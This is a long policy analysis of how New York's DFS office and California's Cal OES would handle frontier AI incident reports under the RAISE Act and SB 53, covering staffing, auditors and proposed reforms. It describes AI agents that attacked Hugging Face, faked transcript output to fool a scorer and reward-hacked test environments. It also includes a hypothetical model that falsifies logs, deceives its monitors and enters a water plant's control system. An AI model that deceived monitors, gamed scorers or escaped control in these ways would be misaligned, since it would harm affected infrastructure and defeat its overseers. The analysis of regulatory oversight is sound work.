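The developer must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if the model's ownership changes or the information changes materially. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed. California has no such register, so Cal OES has to identify the companies that must report to it.

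Registration is a little like a licence in that a company cannot lawfully operate without it, but the act gives the office no stated power to reject a complete statement or to cancel one because a model is dangerous. The first of the three contacts is responsible for "receiving inquiries" from the office and other government bodies, but the act does not add a duty to answer them.

The office can fine a developer $1,000 a day for not registering, but only after notice and a hearing. A full year of fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue that makes a developer "large". The office can also recover unpaid charges. The office relies on the attorney general for anything more serious. The attorney general's larger penalties might also cover a missing disclosure statement, since they apply to any document the act requires a large developer to transmit.

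### The power to make rules

Davis Wright Tremaine described the amended act as giving DFS "broad rulemaking and enforcement authority". The rulemaking authority is indeed broad. The office may adopt whatever regulations it needs to carry out the act, and it may consider making developers report or publish more than the act requires. The act's three examples are information after a critical safety incident, plans and protocols for sharing information, and copies of developers' frontier AI frameworks.

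New York's incident report is as brief as California's and need not explain the cause. The DFS office could remedy this, one of the main weaknesses of the Californian system, with a rule requiring a second report, perhaps 30 days later, that gives the cause, the repair and a list of the records the company has kept. A large developer that ignored the rule might then face penalties sought by the attorney general for failing to transmit a required document.

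The statute provides that the office "may consider" additional requirements, and a company could argue in court that this does not allow the office to impose them. That argument would probably fail, because the previous sentence of the statute grants a general power to make rules and the clause would otherwise have no effect.

Rules about reporting are also easier to defend than rules about safety itself. The act requires a developer to describe how it handles catastrophic risk but does not define how much risk is too much. In May 2026, State Senator Andrew Gounardes, the RAISE Act's Senate sponsor, introduced a bill to address this. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) would require the office to adopt minimum standards for developers' frameworks by July 2028 to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The office would have to consult academics,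 civil society, the attorney general and developers, and review the standards every year.

The bill would restore some of what the June 2025 version attempted with its ban on unreasonably risky releases. It would also demand much more of the office's staff. Checking whether a framework covers ten subjects is clerical work, but setting a standard for each subject requires people who know how developers test models.

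### Summaries, sharing and the annual report

Large developers must send the DFS office their internal-use risk summaries every three months, as in California. A developer can propose a different schedule, but in New York the office has to agree to it, so a developer can't switch to annual reports on its own.

New York's office may also send the summaries and incident reports to other government bodies, and it must consider sending them to the attorney general. Cal OES has clear authority to share incident and whistleblower reports, but not summaries. If a New York summary showed that a company's monitoring had stopped working, staff could pass it on before an incident occurred. The act does not limit the recipients to agencies in New York, so they could include Cal OES.

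*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Keshav Narayan, 2026) argued that this could be done on a larger scale if states exchanged confidential AI reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Narayan was concerned that some of the gravest risks may appear in models that developers run internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public products. The proposal would give states without their own AI laws access to information they could not otherwise demand. One difficulty is keeping the reports confidential. New York exempts the reports it transmits from its own public-records law, but it cannot exempt them from other states' laws.

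The New York exemption appears to contain a mistake. It covers reports on internal use submitted under section 1421 of the act, but section 1422 imposes the duty to submit the summaries. A court would probably read the clause as the drafters meant it, and other exemptions may protect much of the material. Still, companies are likely to want the Legislature to correct the mistake before they write candidly.

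Both states let a developer follow an approved federal reporting rule instead of the state one. In New York, a developer that does so must send the office a copy of each incident report when it sends the original to the federal government, so the state could approve a federal rule and still learn of incidents. California's law does not include this requirement.

The office's annual reports, which begin in 2028, must include anonymized totals of incidents, any recommended changes to the act, and any other information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The last category is broad enough to include what the office has learned from the internal-use risk summaries. The office must send the reports to the governor and legislative leaders. The statute does not expressly require publication, but the governor's September announcement promised a public report (WRFA's *AI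 Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026)).

### The invented incident in New York

The case of the falsified activity logs proceeds differently under New York's deadlines. The table adds a time of day to the first two events because those deadlines are measured in hours.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March, 10 a.m. | An engineer notices gaps in the logs. | A report by 10 a.m. on 11 March, if the gaps alone support a reasonable belief that there has been an incident. | Possibly a report by 23 March. |
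| 10 March, 10 a.m. | The safety team concludes that the model deceived its monitors in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. | A report to the DFS office by 10 a.m. on 13 March. | A report to Cal OES by 25 March. |
| 12 March, 3 p.m. | The team finds the model in a water treatment plant's control system. | Notice to an appropriate authority by 3 p.m. on 13 March. | The same. |
| 31 March | The internal-use risk summary falls due. | A summary of any assessment, unless the office has agreed to another date. | The same, unless the developer has chosen another reasonable schedule. |
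| 20 April | The developer learns that the model also falsified logs in January. | Nothing, though it may amend its report. | The same. |

The developer would have to report the deception to the DFS office 12 days before it had to tell Cal OES. New York also defines the start of the reporting period more carefully. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or, if earlier, when it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore cannot gain time by delaying its conclusion. It can still argue about whether the gaps in the logs were enough for a reasonable belief, and New York's definition of an incident is as narrow as California's.

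A fast report may also be incomplete. Suppose the developer files on the morning of 12 March, a day early. Its report describes some falsified logs but not the water plant, because nobody yet knows that the plant is involved. When the company finds out that afternoon, it has to warn an appropriate authority, but this could be the county sheriff, and amending the report to the DFS office is optional. The office could spend the weekend believing that the incident involved only falsified logs. It could prevent this with a rule requiring developers to update their reports or to copy the office on every emergency notice.

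New York's law also might not apply to the invented model, which works inside the company. The act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. If the model's engineers, computers and users were all in California, it might fall outside the act until it reached a New York water plant. The act would probably cover the model if an employee in New York helped train it or used it at work. This limit matters most for the internal-use risk summaries, because the models they concern may have no customers in any state.

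### "Assess" means charge

Several accounts of the law report that the DFS office will "assess" large frontier developers. Government Technology mentioned this alongside the duty to issue annual reports, so a reader would naturally think the office will evaluate the companies' safety. If that were right, the office would be close to a testing agency.

Under the act, large developers "shall be assessed in pro rata shares" to defray the costs of administering it. "Assessed" here means charged, not evaluated for safety, because the shares are proportional and the next subdivision penalizes a company that fails to pay an assessment on time. Elsewhere in the act, "assess" and "assessment" do refer to evaluating catastrophic risk, but the developer does that evaluation. No clause gives the office the power to test a model, enter a company's premises or appoint an outside evaluator to do so.

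The office may evaluate what it receives, and it must review incident reports. It could also hire specialists to compare companies' frameworks or test publicly available models, and the charge could pay for this work if it counted as administering the act. But the office would have no right to see unreleased models or the records behind what a developer reports.

### How the charge works

DFS has long charged banks and insurers for the cost of regulating them. LegiScan's *NY A09008* shows that the state's 2022 budget legislation extended the practice to virtual currency companies. Under its rules for those companies, DFS sends quarterly bills based on its expected costs and settles the difference once it knows its actual costs.

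The RAISE Act applies the same principle but requires only "pro rata" shares, meaning proportional ones, without specifying what they should be proportional to. Suppose that administering the law costs a hypothetical $3 million a year and that five large developers register. Equal shares would be $600,000 each, about as much as California budgets for all of Cal OES's work on SB 53. If the department divided the cost by revenue instead, a company with 60% of the group's combined revenue would pay $1.8 million. Google and Meta would then pay most of the cost because of their advertising revenue, regardless of the risks of their models.

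The charge covers direct and indirect costs, so it can pay for a share of DFS's lawyers, computers and offices as well as the staff who read reports. It should protect the office from the funding problem at Cal OES, where two employees depend on a small item in a tight state budget. But the Legislature still has to authorize the spending and may be reluctant to approve a large staff for a law that covers only a few companies.

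The charge pays only for administering the RAISE Act, so DIGIT needs other money for its work on chatbots and online safety. The clause that allows the charge takes effect with the rest of the act in January 2027. DFS therefore had to pay for its 2026 preparations from another source, which a department with a budget of several hundred million dollars can do easily.

### How ready the office was in late 2026

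On 21 September 2026, 102 days before the RAISE Act took effect, Hochul announced that Marc Gilman would be deputy director for the law. He was the office's first full-time employee. Gilman is a technology lawyer who teaches compliance at Fordham Law School and previously headed compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company in California, according to Spangler (2026), *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*.

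He seems a good choice for the first part of the job, which is to set up registration, design forms and write rules that companies can follow. His published background is in law and compliance rather than in testing AI models, so someone else will have to judge whether a developer has correctly explained why its model falsified a log.

DFS staff with experience in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law, with help from the state's information technology office and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, according to WRFA. More full-time employees were to join in the "coming weeks and months". The announcement gave no number and did not identify a director above Gilman. Asrow's budget testimony in February had described DIGIT's purpose but not its headcount or cost.

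The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, about seven weeks before companies had to be registered, EconoTimes reported. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James had chosen Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her office, to lead her new enforcement unit and was still hiring for it. The office, which will receive the reports, and the unit, which will sue over them, were both assembling their staff in the last weeks before the law began.

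New York's ordinary procedure requires 60 days of public comment on a proposed rule, so any rule proposed after the beginning of November would not be in force when the law takes effect unless DFS used its emergency procedure. Reporting can begin without regulations because the statute lists what a report must contain. But the office cannot exercise its most useful powers, such as requiring follow-up reports, until it writes rules for them.

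DFS as a whole is better able to help than the size of its new office suggests. The proposed budget for 2025-26 gave it 1,441 employees and $471 million, according to PEF's *DFS FY26 Narrative* (2025), an analysis by a public employees' union. Cal OES has more employees, but DFS mostly reads companies' filings, questions the companies and writes rules, which is similar to the work the RAISE Act requires. The department expected to lose 194 people that year and hire 244, so it recruits regularly. It also expected to spend $18 million on about 58 contract staff, and could presumably hire AI specialists on contract too.

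DFS can also grow a team quickly. Asrow told legislators that the department had increased the staff of its Insurance Frauds Bureau by 28% in six months. But experts in frontier AI are much harder to recruit than fraud investigators, because the companies they would oversee can pay them several times a state salary.

### What DFS learned from cybersecurity

DFS has already had to learn two other technical subjects, including cybersecurity, which is the best reason to think that a financial regulator can learn about AI. In 2017, it adopted a cybersecurity regulation for the banks, insurers and other companies it licenses. They must notify DFS within 72 hours of determining that a reportable incident has occurred. The RAISE Act's deadline closely resembles this one.

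DFS kept developing the regulation after adopting it. According to Asrow, it finished a two-year phase-in of amended requirements in November 2025 and also issued new guidance on the risks of relying on outside technology suppliers. The phased schedule gave businesses time to comply, and it suggests how the department might tighten AI reporting over several years. It also suggests that the rules will change more slowly than AI models, which developers replace every few months.

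DFS's enforcement record is useful but slow. In May 2019, the public learned that a flaw in a website of First American, a title insurer, had exposed customers' records. DFS charged the company in July 2020, in its first case under the cybersecurity regulation, and settled for $1 million in November 2023, four and a half years after the exposure became public.

A smaller case is more relevant to the RAISE Act. In 2021, the lender Residential Mortgage Services paid $1.5 million after DFS examiners discovered a breach that the company had never reported. DFS could find it because it has the right to examine the businesses it licenses. AI developers do not face these examinations, so a developer that hides an incident from the DFS office does not risk an examiner finding it. An employee might still tell the attorney general, whose office promoted a whistleblower portal for technology workers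 in September 2026.

### What DFS learned from virtual currency

Virtual currency is the closer comparison, because the industry was new and DFS began with little expertise and few other regulators to copy. DFS adopted its licensing rules in 2015, but only three companies held the new licence by January 2017. It did not gain the power to charge the industry for supervision until 2022.

Asrow ran the division responsible for virtual currency from 2022 until she became acting superintendent in October 2025. She told legislators that in this period DFS tripled the size of the virtual currency team, issued 11 pieces of guidance and collected more than $200 million in enforcement actions. She also said that the world regards New York's system as the strongest, which is generous, and the figures are the department's own, presented to the people who decide its budget. But the team's growth is a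 concrete achievement, and it came soon after DFS gained the power to bill virtual currency companies. The AI office will have the same power over the companies it oversees from the day its law takes effect.

One of DFS's larger cases involved Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange it had licensed in 2017. DFS found that the company had let more than 100,000 alerts about suspicious transactions pile up without review. In January 2023, Coinbase agreed to pay a $50 million penalty and spend another $50 million on compliance.

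Finding that backlog took persistence, but any bank examiner would recognize the failing. Much of virtual currency supervision consists of familiar questions about new companies, such as whether they hold their customers' money safely, know who their customers are and watch for money laundering. Cybersecurity is similar, since an examiner who cannot break into a network can still check whether a company uses strong passwords and keeps backups. This experience helps less when a developer reports that its model deceived its monitors. The examiner would have to ask whether the model would do it again under different conditions, and no standard procedure exists for finding out.

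DFS's experience with virtual currency suggests that it can build a specialist team, fund it from the industry and improve its rules over time. That took several years, and DFS could learn from licensing and examining companies. The RAISE Act provides the funding and rulemaking power but not the examinations, which are how regulators usually find out what companies have left out of their reports.

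DFS already has some knowledge of AI, mostly as a product that financial companies buy. In 2024, it issued guidance on AI in insurance pricing, cybersecurity and customer service at virtual currency companies. At the end of 2025, it adopted its first policy on its own employees' use of AI, and Asrow argued that using the technology helps staff understand its limits. An employee who uses a chatbot to summarize filings does learn that it makes mistakes, but learns little about how to detect deceptive behavior in a model.

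### For and against a financial regulator

Public debate over the RAISE Act has focused on how strict it should be, with much less comment on the choice of DFS. Tech:NYC, which represents technology companies in the city, praised the December agreement as a model of "responsible and balanced AI policy" (Samuels, in *Tech:NYC Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act*). Its reasons would apply equally if another agency received the reports. The White House has complained about a patchwork of state laws, which is an objection to New York regulating AI at all, whichever agency does it.

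Hochul justifies placing the office in DFS mainly by citing the department's existing staff. Gounardes has implicitly endorsed the office too, since his bill would put it in charge of setting safety standards for the whole industry. Narayan's proposal suggests another advantage, which is that financial regulators in different states are used to supervising the same companies and sharing confidential information about them.

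Another advantage, which may matter more, is that DFS also receives incident reports from the companies it licenses. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a New York bank. The developer has to report to the DFS office if the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and the bank has to report the intrusion to DFS under the cybersecurity regulation, whether or not it knows who was responsible. The department would then have two accounts from companies with different interests, and it could examine the bank's records to see which was right. In July 2026, the victim, Hugging Face, detected OpenAI's agents. Hearing from victims makes a regulator less dependent on what developers choose to disclose, but this helps DFS only when the victim is a company it licenses.

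The department has also begun warning banks and insurers that the launch of powerful new AI models can be a reason to update their cybersecurity risk assessments, according to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*. The AI office's reports could make such warnings more specific, if DFS can use the information without revealing which developer supplied it.

The main argument against placing the office in DFS is that most of the catastrophes the act describes have nothing to do with finance. The department has no special knowledge of biological weapons and does not send staff to emergencies such as a contaminated reservoir. If a report arrived on a weekend about a model that was helping someone make a pathogen, the office's most important task would be to call the right people at the health department, the state police and the FBI. The Division of Homeland Security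 and Emergency Services would have known whom to call. Its part in preparing for the law may mean that the two agencies have agreed on a procedure, but the statute does not require one, and it sets no deadline for the office to read a report.

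## What checking an incident takes and who outside the agencies could do it

METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face is the best public measure of the work it takes to check a developer's account of an incident. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August 2026. Their report, which OpenAI had requested, was 91 pages long, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

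### Three people, six days and $400,000 of computing

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) relied on more than 70,000 messages and files from a copy of the agents' message board, and on about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript showed what one agent did and its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so three people could not have read them all. The investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of computing that OpenAI provided free. That amount is nearly two-thirds of what Cal OES receives in a year for SB 53.

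The investigators also needed OpenAI's cooperation in smaller ways. The company's filters against hacking interfered with their analysis until OpenAI turned them off. OpenAI eventually let them process text ten times as fast as on their first visit, and nine of its researchers answered their questions at some length.

On the first visit, the investigators had only part of a set of about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out gaps, and by the third visit OpenAI had supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search. To test whether this was enough, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because even an honest company can hand over a misleading selection, a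 state reviewer would be wise to copy this test.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on terms on 29 July, eight days after the company admitted its role, and the report came out four weeks later. That is fast for such a complicated event, but California gives developers only 15 days to report an incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. An agency would therefore have to decide whom to warn long before it had findings like these.

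### What the investigators could and could not establish

The attack had seemed to be an attempt to get the answers to the agents' test, but Wijk and colleagues investigated and found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had figured out how to generate the answers themselves. But they acted on the false assumption that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had used the wrong method to find an answer, so they looked for ways to fake the transcripts.

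At least 96 transcripts contained faked output. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST" instead. All the faking the investigators found was small in scale, but they could not rule out better fakes they had missed.

These details affect whether the attack counted as deception of the developer under SB 53. The agents tried to fool a scoring program and only rarely seemed motivated to avoid detection by humans. OpenAI could argue that it was not the one being deceived, and a state lawyer could reply that the scorer was acting for OpenAI. Both sides would need the transcripts to make their case properly.

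The investigation left out much that a state agency would want to know. OpenAI limited it to seven agreed questions and to events between 26 June and 13 July. The investigators did not examine how training had produced the behavior, whether it was part of a broader pattern, how far the agents had got into OpenAI's own systems, or whether the planned repairs would work.

The public has OpenAI's own account of the training. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it may have inadvertently rewarded agents for exploiting flaws in their test environments. One agent was supposed to recreate a program, but broke into the original, copied the answer and received a reward. OpenAI's admission is frank, but METR did not check it and did not see the company's report before publication.

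OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model responsible for about 95% of the agents, so the investigators also could not run experiments to test whether it would do the same thing again, or something worse, under different conditions. An agency would need that kind of evidence to judge whether a deception had materially increased catastrophic risk.

Relying on AI also weakened the investigation. The investigators mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. In one case, its summary of an agent's attempt to slip malicious code into a Hugging Face project did not make clear that the attempt was deceptive. The investigators noticed no deliberate lying by the model but doubted that they would have detected it. A state that paid for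 its own computing could at least check the results with another company's model.

### Access on the company's terms

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they noted in the text. They also acknowledged that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had affected "judgment calls" in drafting and redaction.

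Readers on the forum LessWrong were harsher. Commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one complained that the team was far too small and its remit far too narrow. Another argued that nobody should call the report independent when the company had such control over it. He suggested that the law should compel access after serious incidents, citing as a model the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US plane crashes.

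The report had some independence, though the second commenter says it had none. It presented evidence of faked logs, which was awkward for OpenAI, and the company supplied more data when the investigators asked. But OpenAI decided whether there would be an investigation and what it would cover, and a company with more to hide could have declined one.

State attorneys general can investigate an incident without being invited. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI the week METR published, Axios reported, and California's did the same in September. An attorney general can obtain the transcripts by subpoena, but the office would still need people who could interpret them.

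### The scale of national institutes

Two national governments employ such people. The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading models before and after release. It has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year (roughly $88 million), about 140 times what Cal OES receives for SB 53. These figures may be a little out of date, because they come from a source that describes the institute as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the British government broke up in 2026.

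The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is much smaller. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts its current funding at $11 million and the administration's request for 2027 at $28 million. The think tank IFP put CAISI's operating budget at $15 million and estimated that the center needed at least $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the president's AI Action Plan. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in January that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

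State budgets give a rough upper limit on what California can pay its own specialists. Cal OES has $618,000 for two positions, or $309,000 each, and the attorney general has $2.1 million for eight, or about $263,000 each. Salaries must be lower than that because the money also has to cover benefits, equipment and other costs. The British budget comes to about $880,000 for each of 100 technical employees, though much of it goes to other staff, grants and computing.

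Pay is only part of the British institute's appeal to recruits. Its chief technology officer came from OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its advertisement for a *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* (2026) offered a direct line to the prime minister's office. The institute can also offer early access to unreleased models. Cal OES and the DFS office cannot, so they would probably struggle to attract the same people even if they paid as much.

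The METR investigation is a better guide to a state agency's costs than these institutes are, because they study many kinds of risk all year round and neither state needs to do that. At $400,000 each, investigations of the 80 or more losses of control that OpenAI reportedly admitted would cost at least $32 million in computing alone, more than the whole budget requested for CAISI. Most of those incidents would need far less work, but someone would have to decide which ones to investigate further.

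### California's private auditors

In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws, both administered by GovOps, that could give the state more outside help. SB 813 creates "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that GovOps recognizes for their expertise in assessing AI risk. AB 1405 creates a wider register of AI auditors. The table draws on the texts in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

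| | SB 813: verification organizations | AB 1405: registered auditors |
|---|---|---|
| What GovOps looks at | Technical expertise, methods, conflicts of interest and independence | Contact details, certifications, a short description and the auditor's procedures |
| Who pays | The company under assessment may pay market rates, but not on terms that depend on the result | The audited company may pay for the audit; auditors pay an annual fee to register |
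| Must a developer hire one? | No | No, but from 2029 only registered auditors may carry out audits of compliance with state law |
| Deadline in the law | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |
| Deadline in Newsom's order | 1 May 2027 | 1 December 2027 |

California's executive order of 18 September set the earlier deadlines. GovOps must publish its criteria and application requirements by May and open the register by December. It will approve the first organization sometime after it publishes the criteria. The ban on unregistered auditors still begins in January 2029. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, could change either new deadline.

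An audit under AB 1405 examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Under SB 53, an auditor could therefore check whether a large developer had done the tests it promised in its framework. The audit report must describe any deficiencies and any gaps in the auditor's access to evidence. The report would be very useful to Cal OES, but the law requires the auditor to give it only to the company.

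SB 813 has the same limitation. An approved organization must report its methods and any changes in its funding to GovOps and the Legislature each year, but it does not have to report its findings about particular companies. If Cal OES wanted to see an audit after an incident, it would have to ask the developer. A developer might volunteer a favorable one, especially since SB 813 makes an audit that meets the recognized standards relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm from AI.

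The state also has little say over how the auditors test models. An earlier version of SB 813 would have set up a commission to write a minimum standard and an advanced safety standard, according to the California Assembly's *SB 813*. Under the final law, applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and GovOps considers existing standards when deciding whether to approve them. Two approved organizations could therefore test the same model differently and reach different conclusions.

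The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported that GovOps expected an earlier version of the bill creating the register to cost between $5 million and $10 million a year. That is at least eight times Cal OES's budget for SB 53, although the register covers auditors of all kinds of AI and the fees should recover some of the cost.

### The pressure to stay on good terms

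Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

Both California laws address this mainly by restricting fees and employment. SB 813 prohibits fees that depend on the result. AB 1405 bars people from auditing work they were responsible for at the same company in the previous 12 months, and from seeking a job there during the audit. An earlier draft would also have barred them from working there for a year afterwards, but legislators dropped that rule, so an auditor can now join the company as soon as the audit ends.

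METR's experience suggests that rules about fees will not be enough to protect auditors from pressure by the companies they audit. METR took no payment from OpenAI but still felt pressure because it needed OpenAI's permission to do the work. An auditor can do without any single fee more easily than it can do without access to the leading models, which only a few companies control.

The experts who advised Newsom in November proposed, alongside licensing, that the state consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose. This would address the problem more directly, because an auditor could criticize one developer without worrying about being invited again. It would work only if developers had to admit the auditor and hand over the records, and SB 813 does not require them to admit anyone. The experts also suggested a surcharge on audit fees to pay for CalCompute,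 a planned public computing cluster. That might help researchers, but it would have no obvious effect on auditors' independence.

The supply of qualified people is another constraint. The Carnegie study by Ziosi and others concluded that California would have to strengthen its system for evaluating AI models. Experts also move between overseeing the industry and working in it. Besides the contributor to the study who went to Cal OES, one now works at Anthropic and another at OpenAI.

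### Federal incident reports

The federal government began building its own reporting system in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on government websites. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. According to Hoefer, it put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing the reporting process. The next day, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced agents.

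These recommended practices would produce much better evidence than either state's four-item report. They include keeping logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstructing what the agents did, finding the root cause, and strengthening controls before restarting the system. They also cover near misses, which are events that fell short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Companies that followed these practices would already have most of the evidence a state investigator would need.

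The guidance provides for sharing this information with NIST, the NSA and CISA, but does not give the states a right to copies. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act entitles a state agency to reports that a company makes voluntarily to the federal government. Cal OES may learn of some incidents informally, since its cybersecurity center works with the FBI and CISA, but federal officials would decide what to pass on.

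They may have good reasons to hold back. Hoefer pointed out that a candid report is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. A company might tell CISA less if it expected the report to reach a state whose attorney general was suing it. A written agreement limiting how states could use the reports might reassure companies but make enforcement harder.

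### How federal law could end the agencies' role

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a rule called preemption. Congress could expressly bar states from regulating how AI companies manage catastrophic risk. A court could also find that SB 53 or the RAISE Act conflicted with a federal law that did not mention the states. In either case, Cal OES and the DFS office could lose the power to require reports.

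Congress had not passed a law of the first kind by mid-November 2026. Newsom's September order called federal action "not forthcoming", and two months later he was still presenting California's plans as a way to fill the gap, Lost Coast Outpost reported. President Trump's December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot cancel a state law by itself, because a judge would first have to find the law invalid. The October practices are voluntary, so they do not displace the states' reporting rules either.

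Preemption would probably hurt New York's office more, because DFS could hardly keep charging developers to administer a law it could no longer enforce. Cal OES would lose a small program. Some related powers would probably survive unless Congress wrote a very broad law. Banks would still have to report computer break-ins to DFS, and Cal-CSIC would still warn of cyberattacks.

A specialist may hesitate to leave an AI company for a state post that Congress could make pointless by preempting the state's law, and a legislature may hesitate to fund the post. The possibility of preemption therefore makes short contracts more attractive to the states, even if Congress never acts.

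### What to buy, what to borrow and what to keep

The states could hire contractors for most of the technical work in an investigation like METR's, such as searching transcripts, testing a public model or looking for signs of faked logs. DFS is better placed to pay, because it could probably charge the cost to developers. Split equally among five large developers, $400,000 of computing would come to $80,000 each. Either agency should sign its contracts before an incident, because finding investigators and agreeing on terms could easily take a week.

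The states could also get some help for free. The AI Security Institute publishes many of its testing tools, including Inspect, and state employees could use them on public models. Cal OES can call on the FBI and CISA in an emergency. The states could turn the federal advice on preserving evidence into a list of questions to ask after an incident.

Contractors are a poor substitute for state staff in deciding what to investigate. Someone has to read a short incident report, notice that it does not explain why the model falsified its logs, and decide whether finding out is worth $400,000. Someone also has to decide whether the legal definition applies, whom to warn, and whether a contractor's conclusions are sound. A contractor that hopes to work for the same developer next year should not make those decisions alone. Someone must also read the quarterly summaries regularly, and California's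 rule limiting access to people with a specific need to know may make it awkward to send them outside the agency.

A core staff of three or four people who understood how developers train and test models could probably handle the ordinary flow of reports from five large companies and supervise outside investigators when something serious happened. They would not all need to be leading researchers, but at least one should have done this kind of testing. However, an expert hired or borrowed by Cal OES or the DFS office would have no more right than the agency itself to see a developer's records unless the developer agreed to open them.

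## California's late-2026 proposals for stronger state powers

On 18 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Governor Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26. It gave GovOps until 16 November to consult Cal OES and recommend changes to California's AI safety laws. GovOps published its report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", on 18 November, and on 7 December legislators introduced bills that would turn much of it into law. SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to order a developer to do anything, and it will stay unchanged unless the Legislature passes one of the bills.

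### What Newsom asked for

In the order, as the State of California published it, Newsom asked whether four changes to the law were technically feasible and likely to work:

- placing independent verification organizations, the private auditors that GovOps will approve under SB 813, inside large developers' labs;
- having outsiders verify developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
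- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which an auditor would keep testing;
- adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the events that developers must report.

Only the last of these could work without approved auditors, and there were none in September. The same order gives GovOps until May 2027 just to publish the criteria for approving them. A law passed early in 2027 could therefore require audits before any auditors had been approved.

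Kuang (2026) points out in *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules* that Newsom had already rejected a kill switch once. That provision, part of SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down their own models. The November report's proposal goes further because it would let a state official order a shutdown.

Four outside experts advised GovOps. Alondra Nelson, Rob Reich and Gillian Hadfield are professors who study how to govern new technology, and Jason Goldman was the first White House chief digital officer.

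### The ASSURE Act

The bill closest to the report is AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act. Its author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chairs the Assembly committee that examined SB 53. In her summary of the bill, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), she argues that the public knows about recent losses of control mostly because companies chose to disclose them. AB 1 would amend SB 53 and give Cal OES the power to issue emergency orders.

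It would also cover more companies. *RTFB*, a blogger's guide to the new bills, reports that the computing threshold would fall to 10^25 operations, a tenth of the present one (Mowshowitz, 2026). A company would count as a large frontier developer if it spent more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, whatever its revenue. Spending is a better test than revenue of who might build something dangerous, since a well-funded company can train a very capable model before it has anything to sell.

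### Faster reports, and more of them

The November report proposes shortening the deadline for reporting most incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). AB 1 would shorten it further.

| | Most reportable incidents | Imminent danger |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | 15 days | 24 hours |
| RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | 72 hours | 24 hours |
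| GovOps report (recommendation) | 48 hours | 24 hours |
| AB 1 (bill) | 24 hours | 1 hour |

In the invented case of the falsified logs, the safety team concludes at 10 a.m. on 10 March 2027 that the model deceived its monitors. The team finds the model in the water plant's control system at 3 p.m. on 12 March. SB 53 gives the company until 25 March to report the logs to Cal OES. Cal OES would receive the report at least five hours before the team found the model under a 48-hour deadline, and at least 29 hours before under AB 1's deadline.

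A company reporting on the first or second day, though, can warn the state but usually can't explain much, as METR's experience at OpenAI suggests. A short deadline should therefore come with a duty to send updates.

A wider definition of an incident would also shift work from developers to the state. If every loss of control were reportable, Cal OES would have to identify the serious ones, which SB 53 mostly leaves to developers.

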